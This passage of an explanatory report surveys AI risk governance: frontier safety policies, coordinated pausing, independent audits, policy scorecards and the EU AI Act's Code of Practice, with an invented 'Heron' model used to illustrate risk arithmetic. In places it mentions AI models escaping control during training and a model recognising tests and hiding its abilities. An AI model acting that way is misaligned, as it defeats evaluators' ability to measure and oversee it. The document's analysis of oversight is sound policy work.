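An AI model may cause harm during training if it escapes control, whereas an aircraft becomes dangerous when it starts to fly. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their tests throughout training and after release, trying at least as hard as a real attacker would. Developers should also watch for changes outside the model, because a rise in AI-assisted crime or a new tool can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

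In their scheme, each risk has an owner, a senior manager who makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the owners but owns no risks, so that deadlines and sales targets have less influence on the advice. The board oversees management. Internal auditors report to a committee of the board, and outside auditors check the tests and run their own. A risk register records each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, and what remains to be done. After an accident, it would be fairly easy to find out who had accepted which risks.

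Outside auditors are the main check on compliance, but many of them depend on the company they audit. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external audits in which the developer chose the auditor, paid for the work, defined its scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include shared funding, auditors whom a regulator assigns in rotation and a legal right to publish critical findings. The auditors' level of access also matters, because tests that use only a model's outputs tend to miss risks.

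*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes weighting hours of expert testing by the auditor's independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's weights might count in full, and an hour with only ordinary outside access might count as 0.2. A company that reported 1,000 hours of testing with ordinary access would then get credit for 200, even if the testers were entirely independent. Mehta presents these numbers as placeholders, but discounting hours this way would make it harder to pass off shallow testing as thorough.

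Mehta also points out that finding a risk doesn't mean anyone acts on it. His model is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Companies, researchers and government testers would report dangerous findings to a government clearing house, which would pass them to standing groups with measures prepared in advance. The groups would include government evaluators, outside experts and company staff, who would have to step aside when their own company was involved. Faster growth in models' abilities would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. The proposal covers risks shared between companies, which SaferAI's company-level framework largely leaves out. For example, a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on similar models elsewhere before any single company has finished its review. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot for models that companies use internally, since the American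 bodies he has in mind have no power to demand reports.

### What nuclear power and aviation do differently

Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In all four industries, a public authority defines acceptable risk and companies must prove that they meet the standard. All companies of the same kind in a country follow the same rules. Inspectors visit repeatedly, and nuclear operators, drug makers and airlines need licences that the authority can refuse or withdraw. In AI, they found mostly voluntary commitments, loosely defined danger signs and no continuous outside inspection. Laws in the European Union and the United States now require some of what was missing.

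The older industries don't all rely on a single numerical limit. France limits the risk of reactor failure to about one in 100,000 per reactor per year, which is stricter than the American limit. Britain relies more on safety cases that the regulator judges one by one, and Australia's aviation authority uses individual safety cases partly to accommodate new machines such as drones. Medicines regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects and may revise their judgment after it goes on sale.

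AI, like medicines, has large benefits and effects that are hard to predict. But the person who takes a drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects, whereas an attack on a hospital carried out with a model's help harms patients whether or not they have ever used AI. Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, and its regulators set limits on the danger to people outside the plant.

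Some of these industries got their current rules only after disasters. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. Drug regulation took its modern shape after thalidomide and other scandals. Behrens and Özcan conclude that AI regulators should copy these industries' current systems before a disaster happens. That is sensible, but an AI regulator that acts earlier has to set its limits with less evidence, because the older regulators learnt from disasters what to measure.

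### An invented example

Suppose the company from the first section is about to release Heron. Its experts think there is a 5% chance that Heron can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If Heron has this ability, the company's test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The company won't release Heron if the test detects the ability. Both numbers are invented.

The test misses the ability 20% of the time, so the chance that Heron has it and passes anyway is 5% × 20%, or 1%. Without the test, the chance would be 5%. But if the regulator tolerates at most a 0.1% chance that a model goes on sale with this ability open to the public, Heron's risk is still ten times the limit after it passes the test.

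Now suppose the company waits six months. If it puts Heron on a server and sends everyone on holiday, the chance on the day of release is still 1%. The time has to change one of the numbers:

| What the company does in six months | Chance that Heron has the ability | Chance that the test misses it | Chance that users get past the filters | Chance that the public can use the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
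| Nothing | 5% | 20% | 100% (no filters) | 1% |
| Improves the test | 5% | 2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Adds filters even though Heron passed | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Retrains Heron without the relevant biology | 0.5% | 20% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Makes smaller improvements to all three | 2% | 10% | 50% | 0.1% |

The delay could also make things worse. If the company spends the six months making Heron better at science, the 5% may rise to 10%, which would double the result. But a delay can also have benefits that the table leaves out. Nobody can misuse Heron through the public product while it is not on sale, and health authorities could use the time to stock vaccines, which would reduce the harm from a later attack.

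The inputs to this calculation are difficult to obtain. To measure how often the test works, researchers could deliberately train 20 models to have the dangerous ability and see how many the test finds. If it finds 16, the measured rate is 80%, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and 94%. Heron's 1% then becomes a range from 0.3% to 2.2%, even if the experts' 5% is exactly right. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the test works at least 98% of the time, researchers would need it to find the ability in about 150 models in a row. And if Heron recognises tests and hides what it can do, success with models that don't is weak evidence that the test would work on Heron.

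A second test helps less than expected when both tests fail for the same reason. If two tests each miss 20% of cases for unrelated reasons, only 4% of cases are missed by both, and the result falls to 0.2%. But if both miss the ability because the testers didn't know the right way to ask, the second test adds almost nothing.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues therefore call for large safety margins in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They argue that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model may show it in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. For Heron, this might mean aiming for 0.02% to be reasonably sure of staying below 0.1%.

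Even if each model meets a strict limit, the risks can add up across models. If ten companies each release four models a year, and every model just meets the 0.1% limit, the chance that at least one of the 40 gives the public the dangerous ability is about 4% a year, assuming the cases are independent. The industry as a whole therefore needs a risk tolerance, which no single company can set.

### Objections to the method

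Critics doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Karnofsky, who defends rough methods, largely concedes this for weapons, since there are no cases of the most worrying AI-assisted attacks to study and no statistics on their frequency. Ziosi and colleagues add that a numerical score can give a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare very different risks.

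Engineers can estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into more common events. A nuclear operator can estimate the chance of a meltdown without having seen many, because pumps and valves fail often enough to supply data. The method works fairly well for cybercrime, where many of the steps are familiar. It works less well when an intelligent opponent adapts to the safeguards. For loss of control, researchers aren't sure they have listed all the steps. In such cases a number may still help people see where they disagree, but it would be a mistake to treat it like the aviation figure.

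Bengio, Hinton and colleagues respond to the uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on developers. A developer would have to present a safety case, which argues that its model's risks are below a limit set by the government, and the government would have experts examine the argument. They think people who disagree about the future of AI could accept this, because it is easy to show that a weak model is safe. But Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases, which engineers designed for mature systems, suit a technology that changes so quickly. A well-constructed argument about known hazards can also create false confidence about unknown ones.

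Another objection is that setting a risk tolerance is a political choice, even though it looks technical. Scientific evidence may show that a model carries a 1% risk, but not whether the benefits are worth it or who should bear the harm. In its comments on a draft of NIST's framework, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out that societies differ in how much risk they tolerate, and wanted the communities that AI affects to be key decision-makers, not just consultants. Choosing which harms to include is just as political. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework.

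Campos and colleagues largely agree. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and that developers should consult the public if they have to set it themselves in the meantime. People can dispute an explicit number. A company that never states its tolerance still has one, but outsiders have to infer it from what the company releases. Under the interim arrangement, however, executives and investors would decide how much danger to accept on behalf of people who don't share their profits, and a consultation doesn't stop them from choosing a figure that suits them.

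Another problem, which the law professor Margot Kaminski raises in "Regulating the Risks of AI" (2023), is that risk regulation tends to assume that the technology will go ahead. The sequence of steps encourages this assumption. A company defines the product, finds its risks, reduces them to an acceptable level and then releases it, with little discussion of whether anyone needs it. The company may also have spent a billion dollars on the model before it estimates the risks.

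The NIST framework partly answers the objection by making everyone involved in an AI system jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is an "appropriate or necessary tool" for the purpose. Both NIST's and SaferAI's frameworks also include halts, so the method can produce a refusal. But NIST's framework is voluntary, and most of the people involved want the system to exist. A licence that a regulator can refuse answers the objection better, provided that the company must apply before it trains the model. Gasser's red lines would also help, since they rule out some uses before anyone calculates the risks.

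### Build rough methods now, or wait for good ones

Risk management for AI may take decades to mature, while frontier models change within months. In a piece for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky argues that companies should make rough commitments early and improve them over time, as technology companies do with their products. He would rather critics ask how often a company revises its commitments, and whether it resolves the questions it left open, than whether the first version was rigorous.

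Governments can't revise laws so quickly. Karnofsky therefore suggests laws that require companies to publish their practices and accept outside audits but let them decide the details. Governments could also set up expert institutes with limited powers, or give courts general guidance on lawsuits over AI harm. None of these fairly cautious measures would by itself stop a company whose methods were too poor to show whether its model was dangerous.

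People who want development to wait can accept that rough methods are better than none and still object to using them on dangerous models, because a missed weapons ability may show no sign for a year and then lead to a catastrophe. In the invented example, if the company released ten models like Heron, each with a 1% risk of having the ability, there would be about a 90% chance that none had it, and the company might well conclude that its tests were excellent.

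Stopping development until risk-management methods are mature has a serious drawback of its own, because people learn to manage risks partly by managing them. Researchers would have fewer systems on which to test the methods, and governments might lose interest in funding the work. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose a middle course, in which requirements would tighten automatically as models reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed. Governments would also prepare now to halt development when worrying abilities appeared, until adequate protections were ready.

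How much a pause would limit safety research depends on whether it halts releases or training. Researchers can measure how often a test works, or try to break a filter, on an unreleased model in a secure laboratory, so a halt on releases would leave most of this research possible. A halt on training would confine researchers to existing models. That would have been a severe limit in 2023, but it is a much smaller one now if Amodei is right that researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from current models.

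## Company safety policies that promise to stop under set conditions

SaferAI's framework requires a developer to pause its work when its safeguards fall short. Since 2023, AI companies have made similar promises in published rules that link capability thresholds to safeguards. These documents are generally called frontier safety policies, though Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework.

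### How a policy leads to a halt

In a typical policy, the company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with biological weapons, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, mainly against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company stops developing or releasing the model until they are.

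ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, proposed this design in 2023 as a middle way between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. The two groups could agree on what to do if a test found a danger, even if they disagreed about how likely that was. ARC Evals also wanted outsiders to be able to check that companies kept their promises, and it warned against rushed or opaque changes to those promises.

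Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), as Anthropic (2026) explained when it rewrote the policy. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It also had to define ASL-4 before training models beyond ASL-3.

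Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It says its safety policy pushed it to build them. This supports the idea that the threat of a halt can speed up safety work, although Anthropic is assessing its own policy. Anthropic also found the cost reasonable, so this case is little evidence of what a company would do if the required safeguards were very expensive.

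Many more companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve that had done so. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a policy but not published one, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither.

Each policy restricts only the company that wrote it, and the same company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

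### The 2023 dispute over the policies

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, called such policies "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He also thought companies would give up possible future revenue much more readily than present revenue, so they would accept strict rules while the thresholds were still far off. Once most of the industry had signed up, governments could impose the rules on the rest.

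Hubinger wanted a much harder test for models that might be able to seize control from people. Researchers would have to understand a model's internal workings well enough to show that it was safe. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop training larger models.

His plan depended on reliable tests of what a model can do, which he thought developers could achieve with extra training and careful engineering. By 2026 Anthropic had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

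Hubinger's point about future revenue also raises a problem, because a distant threshold eventually gets close, and a company that wrote its own rule can change it. A company that decides alone when to resume faces the same competitive pressure that made it hurry in the first place.

Siméon Campos, who later co-wrote SaferAI's framework, thought the policies were a poor version of the risk management other industries already had. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he complained that they set thresholds for abilities without stating how much risk was acceptable. One of ARC Evals' examples was a model that would let most people with any life-sciences degree work on a biological weapon as effectively as specialists with doctorates do without AI. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of those people could. Nobody can answer that without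 a stated risk tolerance. Similarly, Anthropic called an escape by an ASL-3 model "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

Campos also objected that the policies had no systematic search for dangers missing from the list. He attacked what he called the "white knight clause" in ARC Evals' proposal, which let a company continue despite the danger if it feared that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. Every company thinks it is one of the careful ones, so every company could use the clause. Anthropic's first policy had a weaker version.

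He was right about the gaps, and most of them remained when Stelling and colleagues scored the policies two years later. His evidence about the size of the danger is much weaker, because it comes from an informal poll of forecasters and researchers he knew. He asked them for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and some gave answers above 1%, up to 5%. Experience can't quickly show whether these estimates are right, since even at 5% a year, each year would have a 95% chance of passing without a catastrophe. But the poll supports his request that independent experts make such estimates for real systems and publish their method.

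Hubinger replied that he agreed the existing policies were insufficient, but he thought the real disagreement was about how they would affect the law. Campos expected governments to copy a weak version and then have too little time to correct it, while Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to create many opportunities for better rules.

GovAI and Anthropic say that company policies helped shape rules in California, New York and the European Union, which fits Hubinger's prediction that voluntary policies would lead to law. But Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that governments had moved slowly and that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, which is closer to what Campos feared.

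Holden Karnofsky supported the policies, although he would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause, possibly lasting decades, with limits on chips and algorithms as well as on training. He worried that campaigning for this would produce only a partial pause. If a law capped large training runs while companies kept buying chips and improving their algorithms, progress could be faster than ever once the cap ended. He thought a wide range of people, including those who considered the danger remote, could agree to a conditional pause, and that this agreement would be valuable in itself.

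*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AI companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. But this is easy to support as long as nobody has specified which abilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which then included ARC Evals, guessed that very good policies, carried out effectively, could cut the risk by a factor of ten. He thought this would still leave a lot of risk, and conceded that people could reasonably object to calling a 1% chance of extinction "responsible". Christiano and Karnofsky both considered regulation necessary. Christiano said he would have had significant reservations about voluntary policies if he had expected them to make regulation harder. He worried mainly about whether companies would adopt and follow good policies.

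### Coordinated pausing

A conditional pause at one company leaves its competitors free to continue, as in the Heron example. Alaga and Schuett, who worked at the same research centre that later analysed Anthropic's policy, proposed in September 2023 that the rivals should stop too. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and withholds related research. It also restricts access to similar models that are already in use.
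3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under outside supervision.
5. The companies resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that triggered the halt.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this:

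| Version | Who tests the models | Who tells the other developers | Who decides when to resume | What enforces the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | The developer, by publishing its results | Each developer | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Agreement between developers | An outside auditor | The developer | The developers together | Penalties in the contract |
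| One shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor's contracts |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator | Fines |

They think companies might realistically accept a shared auditor, and that governments should eventually make the scheme compulsory. But they don't say how dangerous an ability must be to trigger a halt or which models count as similar, and both gaps are serious. One failure would stop the whole industry if every large language model counts as similar, but it may stop no other company if only models with nearly the same design and training data count.

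Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to pause work at the same time are also agreeing to compete less. EU law prohibits and voids agreements that restrict competition. The American Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade, and Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. They suggest that developers make separate commitments without discussing them, or have an auditor report a failed test to the others so that competitors don't have to talk to each other. They say they aren't competition lawyers and recommend that developers get a specialist opinion. Governments could also exempt such agreements, as they have done in other industries.

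A signed agreement might not hold either. A company with a very profitable model could break the contract and pay the penalty, unless the penalty grew with its revenue. The leading developer could trigger a pause to slow its competitors, and if there were several auditors, a company that had fallen behind could trigger one to catch up. Auditors would also have to check that the model on sale was the one they had tested. OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one outside evaluators had examined.

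Research during a pause poses another difficulty. Some safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make it more capable. If companies kept improving their algorithms on smaller models, they could apply all the improvements at once when the pause ended, and the resulting jump in capability might surprise regulators. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during the pause.

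They thought the fear that China would catch up was overblown, because the pauses would be short and American export controls restricted China's access to advanced chips. They also thought that fear of the Communist Party's reaction left Chinese companies with little incentive to build frontier language models. This last argument no longer holds up well, and a pause would now have to account for developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not published even a voluntary policy when Stelling and colleagues made their count.

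### Exceptions for rivals and weaker wording

Without a binding agreement, companies made their safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause in Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Anthropic reasoned that its model would add little risk if another developer had an equally dangerous one with weaker protection, so it might lower the safeguards it required. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy also allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with its competitors' models.

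The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include all three companies, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is true, but each exception can lead to others. If one company drops a safeguard, a second may drop it to match, and a third can then cite both, until the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

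Some companies also weakened their wording without explaining why, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes reflect new knowledge or a wish for more freedom. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and removed its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its final policy also left out the draft's specific thresholds for hacking ability, which Grok 4, released in July, exceeded. Google DeepMind had defined one danger sign as AI research going substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast, but the next version of its policy compared the speed only with "historical rates".

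### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic made the largest change. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to do only what is in the first column. An appendix adds commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are following the industry recommendations too.

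The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is clearest for models that can do most of the work of AI research. It sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Here it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither users backed by the most powerful states nor the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security research, examine how its models behave and publish the results, but it doesn't guarantee that these steps would make the model safe.

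Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its main reason for dropping the pledge. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also cited ambiguous tests and the lack of government action, and expected that one company could not put some later safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research organisation, has judged a security level meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by writing easier requirements for ASL-4, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

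Anthropic gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, which Firstpost reported, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that companies' safety promises were worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

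Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable against a long halt by a single company, but it doesn't explain the change very well. The company already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and its earlier policy already let it lower its safeguards if a rival acted recklessly. The ambiguity of the tests doesn't explain the change very well either. When Anthropic wasn't sure whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It could do that at ASL-3 without losing its position in the industry, but it might have lost that position if it had halted as a precaution.

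Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on wording. The policy had always allowed changes that the board approved and the company published, and no required pause was under way when Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop. But such a promise is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected to face that situation. People who had supported the company or argued against stricter laws because of the pledge had relied on a commitment that Anthropic could remove by itself.

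The new structure is close to what Campos recommended in 2023. He wanted companies to separate what they could do alone from what would be sufficient, and to promise to take the stricter measures if all other large developers did too. He also wanted them to drop the word "responsible", which Anthropic has kept.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant additional risks, including any that do large-scale research without supervision. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a report. Readers will learn more about the risks than they did under the old policy, but if they find a risk unacceptable, they can't make the company stop.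 (Anthropic and OpenAI did both halt some of their training later in 2026.)

Anthropic had issued three further versions of its safety policy by 26 May 2026. Karnofsky had hoped for frequent revisions, but they make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any particular promise.

### How the policies score

Stelling and colleagues turned SaferAI's framework into 65 weighted criteria and scored each of the twelve policies from 0% to 100% on each criterion. They grouped the criteria under four headings of equal weight. One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked all the results. They judged only the text of the policies and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

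| Company | Finding risks | Analysing and judging risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
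| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50% for a clear commitment to stop when safeguards fall short, and no company scored higher. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its "Critical" level but didn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta's commitment applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta might not have to stop if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI said only that it might temporarily shut a system down.

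None of the twelve companies expressed its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, or set a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, such as the highest acceptable success rate for attacks on its filters. All twelve scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best practices reach 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and audit committees, so AI companies could adopt these fairly easily. For analysing risks, the combined best practices reach only 39%, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods yet.

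The percentages should be treated with some caution because SaferAI measured the companies against its own framework and had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A company with a good policy may also fail to follow it. xAI promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Ratings that also consider companies' wider safety practices can look quite different. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, although Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study.

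Anthropic's 34% score is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the pledge to pause. Version 3.0 would presumably lose marks on the same criteria for omitting the pledge and gain some for the Risk Reports and outside reviews.

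## Laws that require risk management in the European Union and the United States

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without outside approval, but a law is harder to drop. The European Union and three American states now have laws that require developers of frontier models to manage the models' risks. Much of the content of these laws comes from the companies' own safety policies, including the use of thresholds that each company sets for itself. Only the European law lets an authority take a dangerous model off the market, and none of the four expressly lets an authority stop a training run.

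### The two parts of the EU AI Act

In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, which Gasser had supported in draft. One part regulates uses of AI, and another regulates general-purpose models.

The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring and systems that exploit people's age or disability to push them into harmful behaviour. These bans are close to what Gasser called red lines. The Act also lists high-risk uses, which are legal if they meet certain conditions. They include sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding who gets credit and controlling the safety parts of a lift or a medical device.

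Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add protective measures for the risks that remain, and tell users what they need to know. It must also test the system against metrics chosen in advance before selling it, and revise its estimates with data from real use. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to check whether the software marks down older women and, if so, correct this before the first sale.

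Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical threshold, so the provider initially decides what is acceptable.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 9 will therefore become binding more than six years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

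A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act regulates the model itself. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk that could spread widely through the EU's economy and society. The provider can try to show that its model is an exception. In the invented example from the first section, both Heron (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP) and the older Egret (8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) are above this threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so the Commission can learn of a model while it is still in training.

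Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

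### Heron under the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and a company could interpret "assess" in many ways, so the EU had independent experts write a Code of Practice with more detailed rules. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on its Safety and Security chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Signing is voluntary. A company that signs gets less paperwork and more legal certainty, while one that doesn't must prove in another way that it fulfils the four duties.

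If Heron's developer has signed and wants to sell Heron in Europe, it first writes a safety framework similar to the policies in the previous section. The framework sets out when the company will test its models, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible.

Next, the company identifies the systemic risks. Every signatory to the Code must examine four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier draft made work on risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. In March 2025 politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to object. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and contrary to what they had agreed. The final Code still leaves risks to fundamental rights and democracy off the list of four,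 but signatories must consider whether their models pose them.

The company then analyses each risk to estimate how likely and how severe it is. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they should also consider the software around a model and the computing resources available when people use it. Heron might fail to plan a laboratory procedure in one attempt but succeed with a search tool and an hour of computing time. The company's risk estimate should reflect the second result.

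In June, Heron guides people with no training in biology through difficult laboratory steps, and the company has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In Commitment 4 of the Code, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to set criteria for acceptable risk and to use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model's development, sale or use. If Heron fails the criteria, the company has to reduce the risk before it carries on. The Code therefore contains a conditional pause, which can cover training and internal use as well as release.

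But the company writes its own criteria, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators set them for the companies they supervise. The Code still improves on the voluntary policies in the previous section, which left the risk tolerance unstated, because a regulator can at least challenge a written criterion.

The company adds filters against biological misuse and better protects Heron's weights from theft. It also needs independent outsiders to evaluate the model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

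The first exception makes sense for a small update, but it creates another moving baseline, because a series of small updates could produce a model very different from the one outsiders last examined. The second exception is harder to defend, because a shortage of evaluators doesn't make Heron any safer. In aviation, a manufacturer that couldn't find an inspector would have to wait.

Before releasing Heron, the company sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report mainly covers the identified risks, their analysis and the measures against them. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so the company can release Heron unless the Commission intervenes.

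The company's duties continue after release. If Heron leads to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the company has two days to report it. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

CSET thinks the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", and AI Frontiers also expected it to make companies' practices safer. The chapter's requirements, as written, clearly support both assessments. But whether companies set strict criteria or convenient ones will depend a good deal on how closely the AI Office reads their reports.

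### What the Commission can do to a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts, with access to the model and its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. Under Article 93 it can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a demand up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

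The Commission could therefore stop the sale of Heron in Europe, but it would have to find grounds first, whereas a nuclear operator can't start a reactor until the regulator is satisfied. Heron could stay on sale while the Commission evaluated it and negotiated with the company. A recall would also achieve little if the company had published Heron's weights.

Article 93 gives the Commission power over the market, so it doesn't provide a clear way to end a training run in Texas. The company could also withdraw Heron from Europe and continue selling it in America, or reserve it for its own researchers. Losing European customers is expensive, so the Commission has considerable influence over companies that want to sell in Europe, but much less over one that doesn't plan to release its model.

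### Three American state laws

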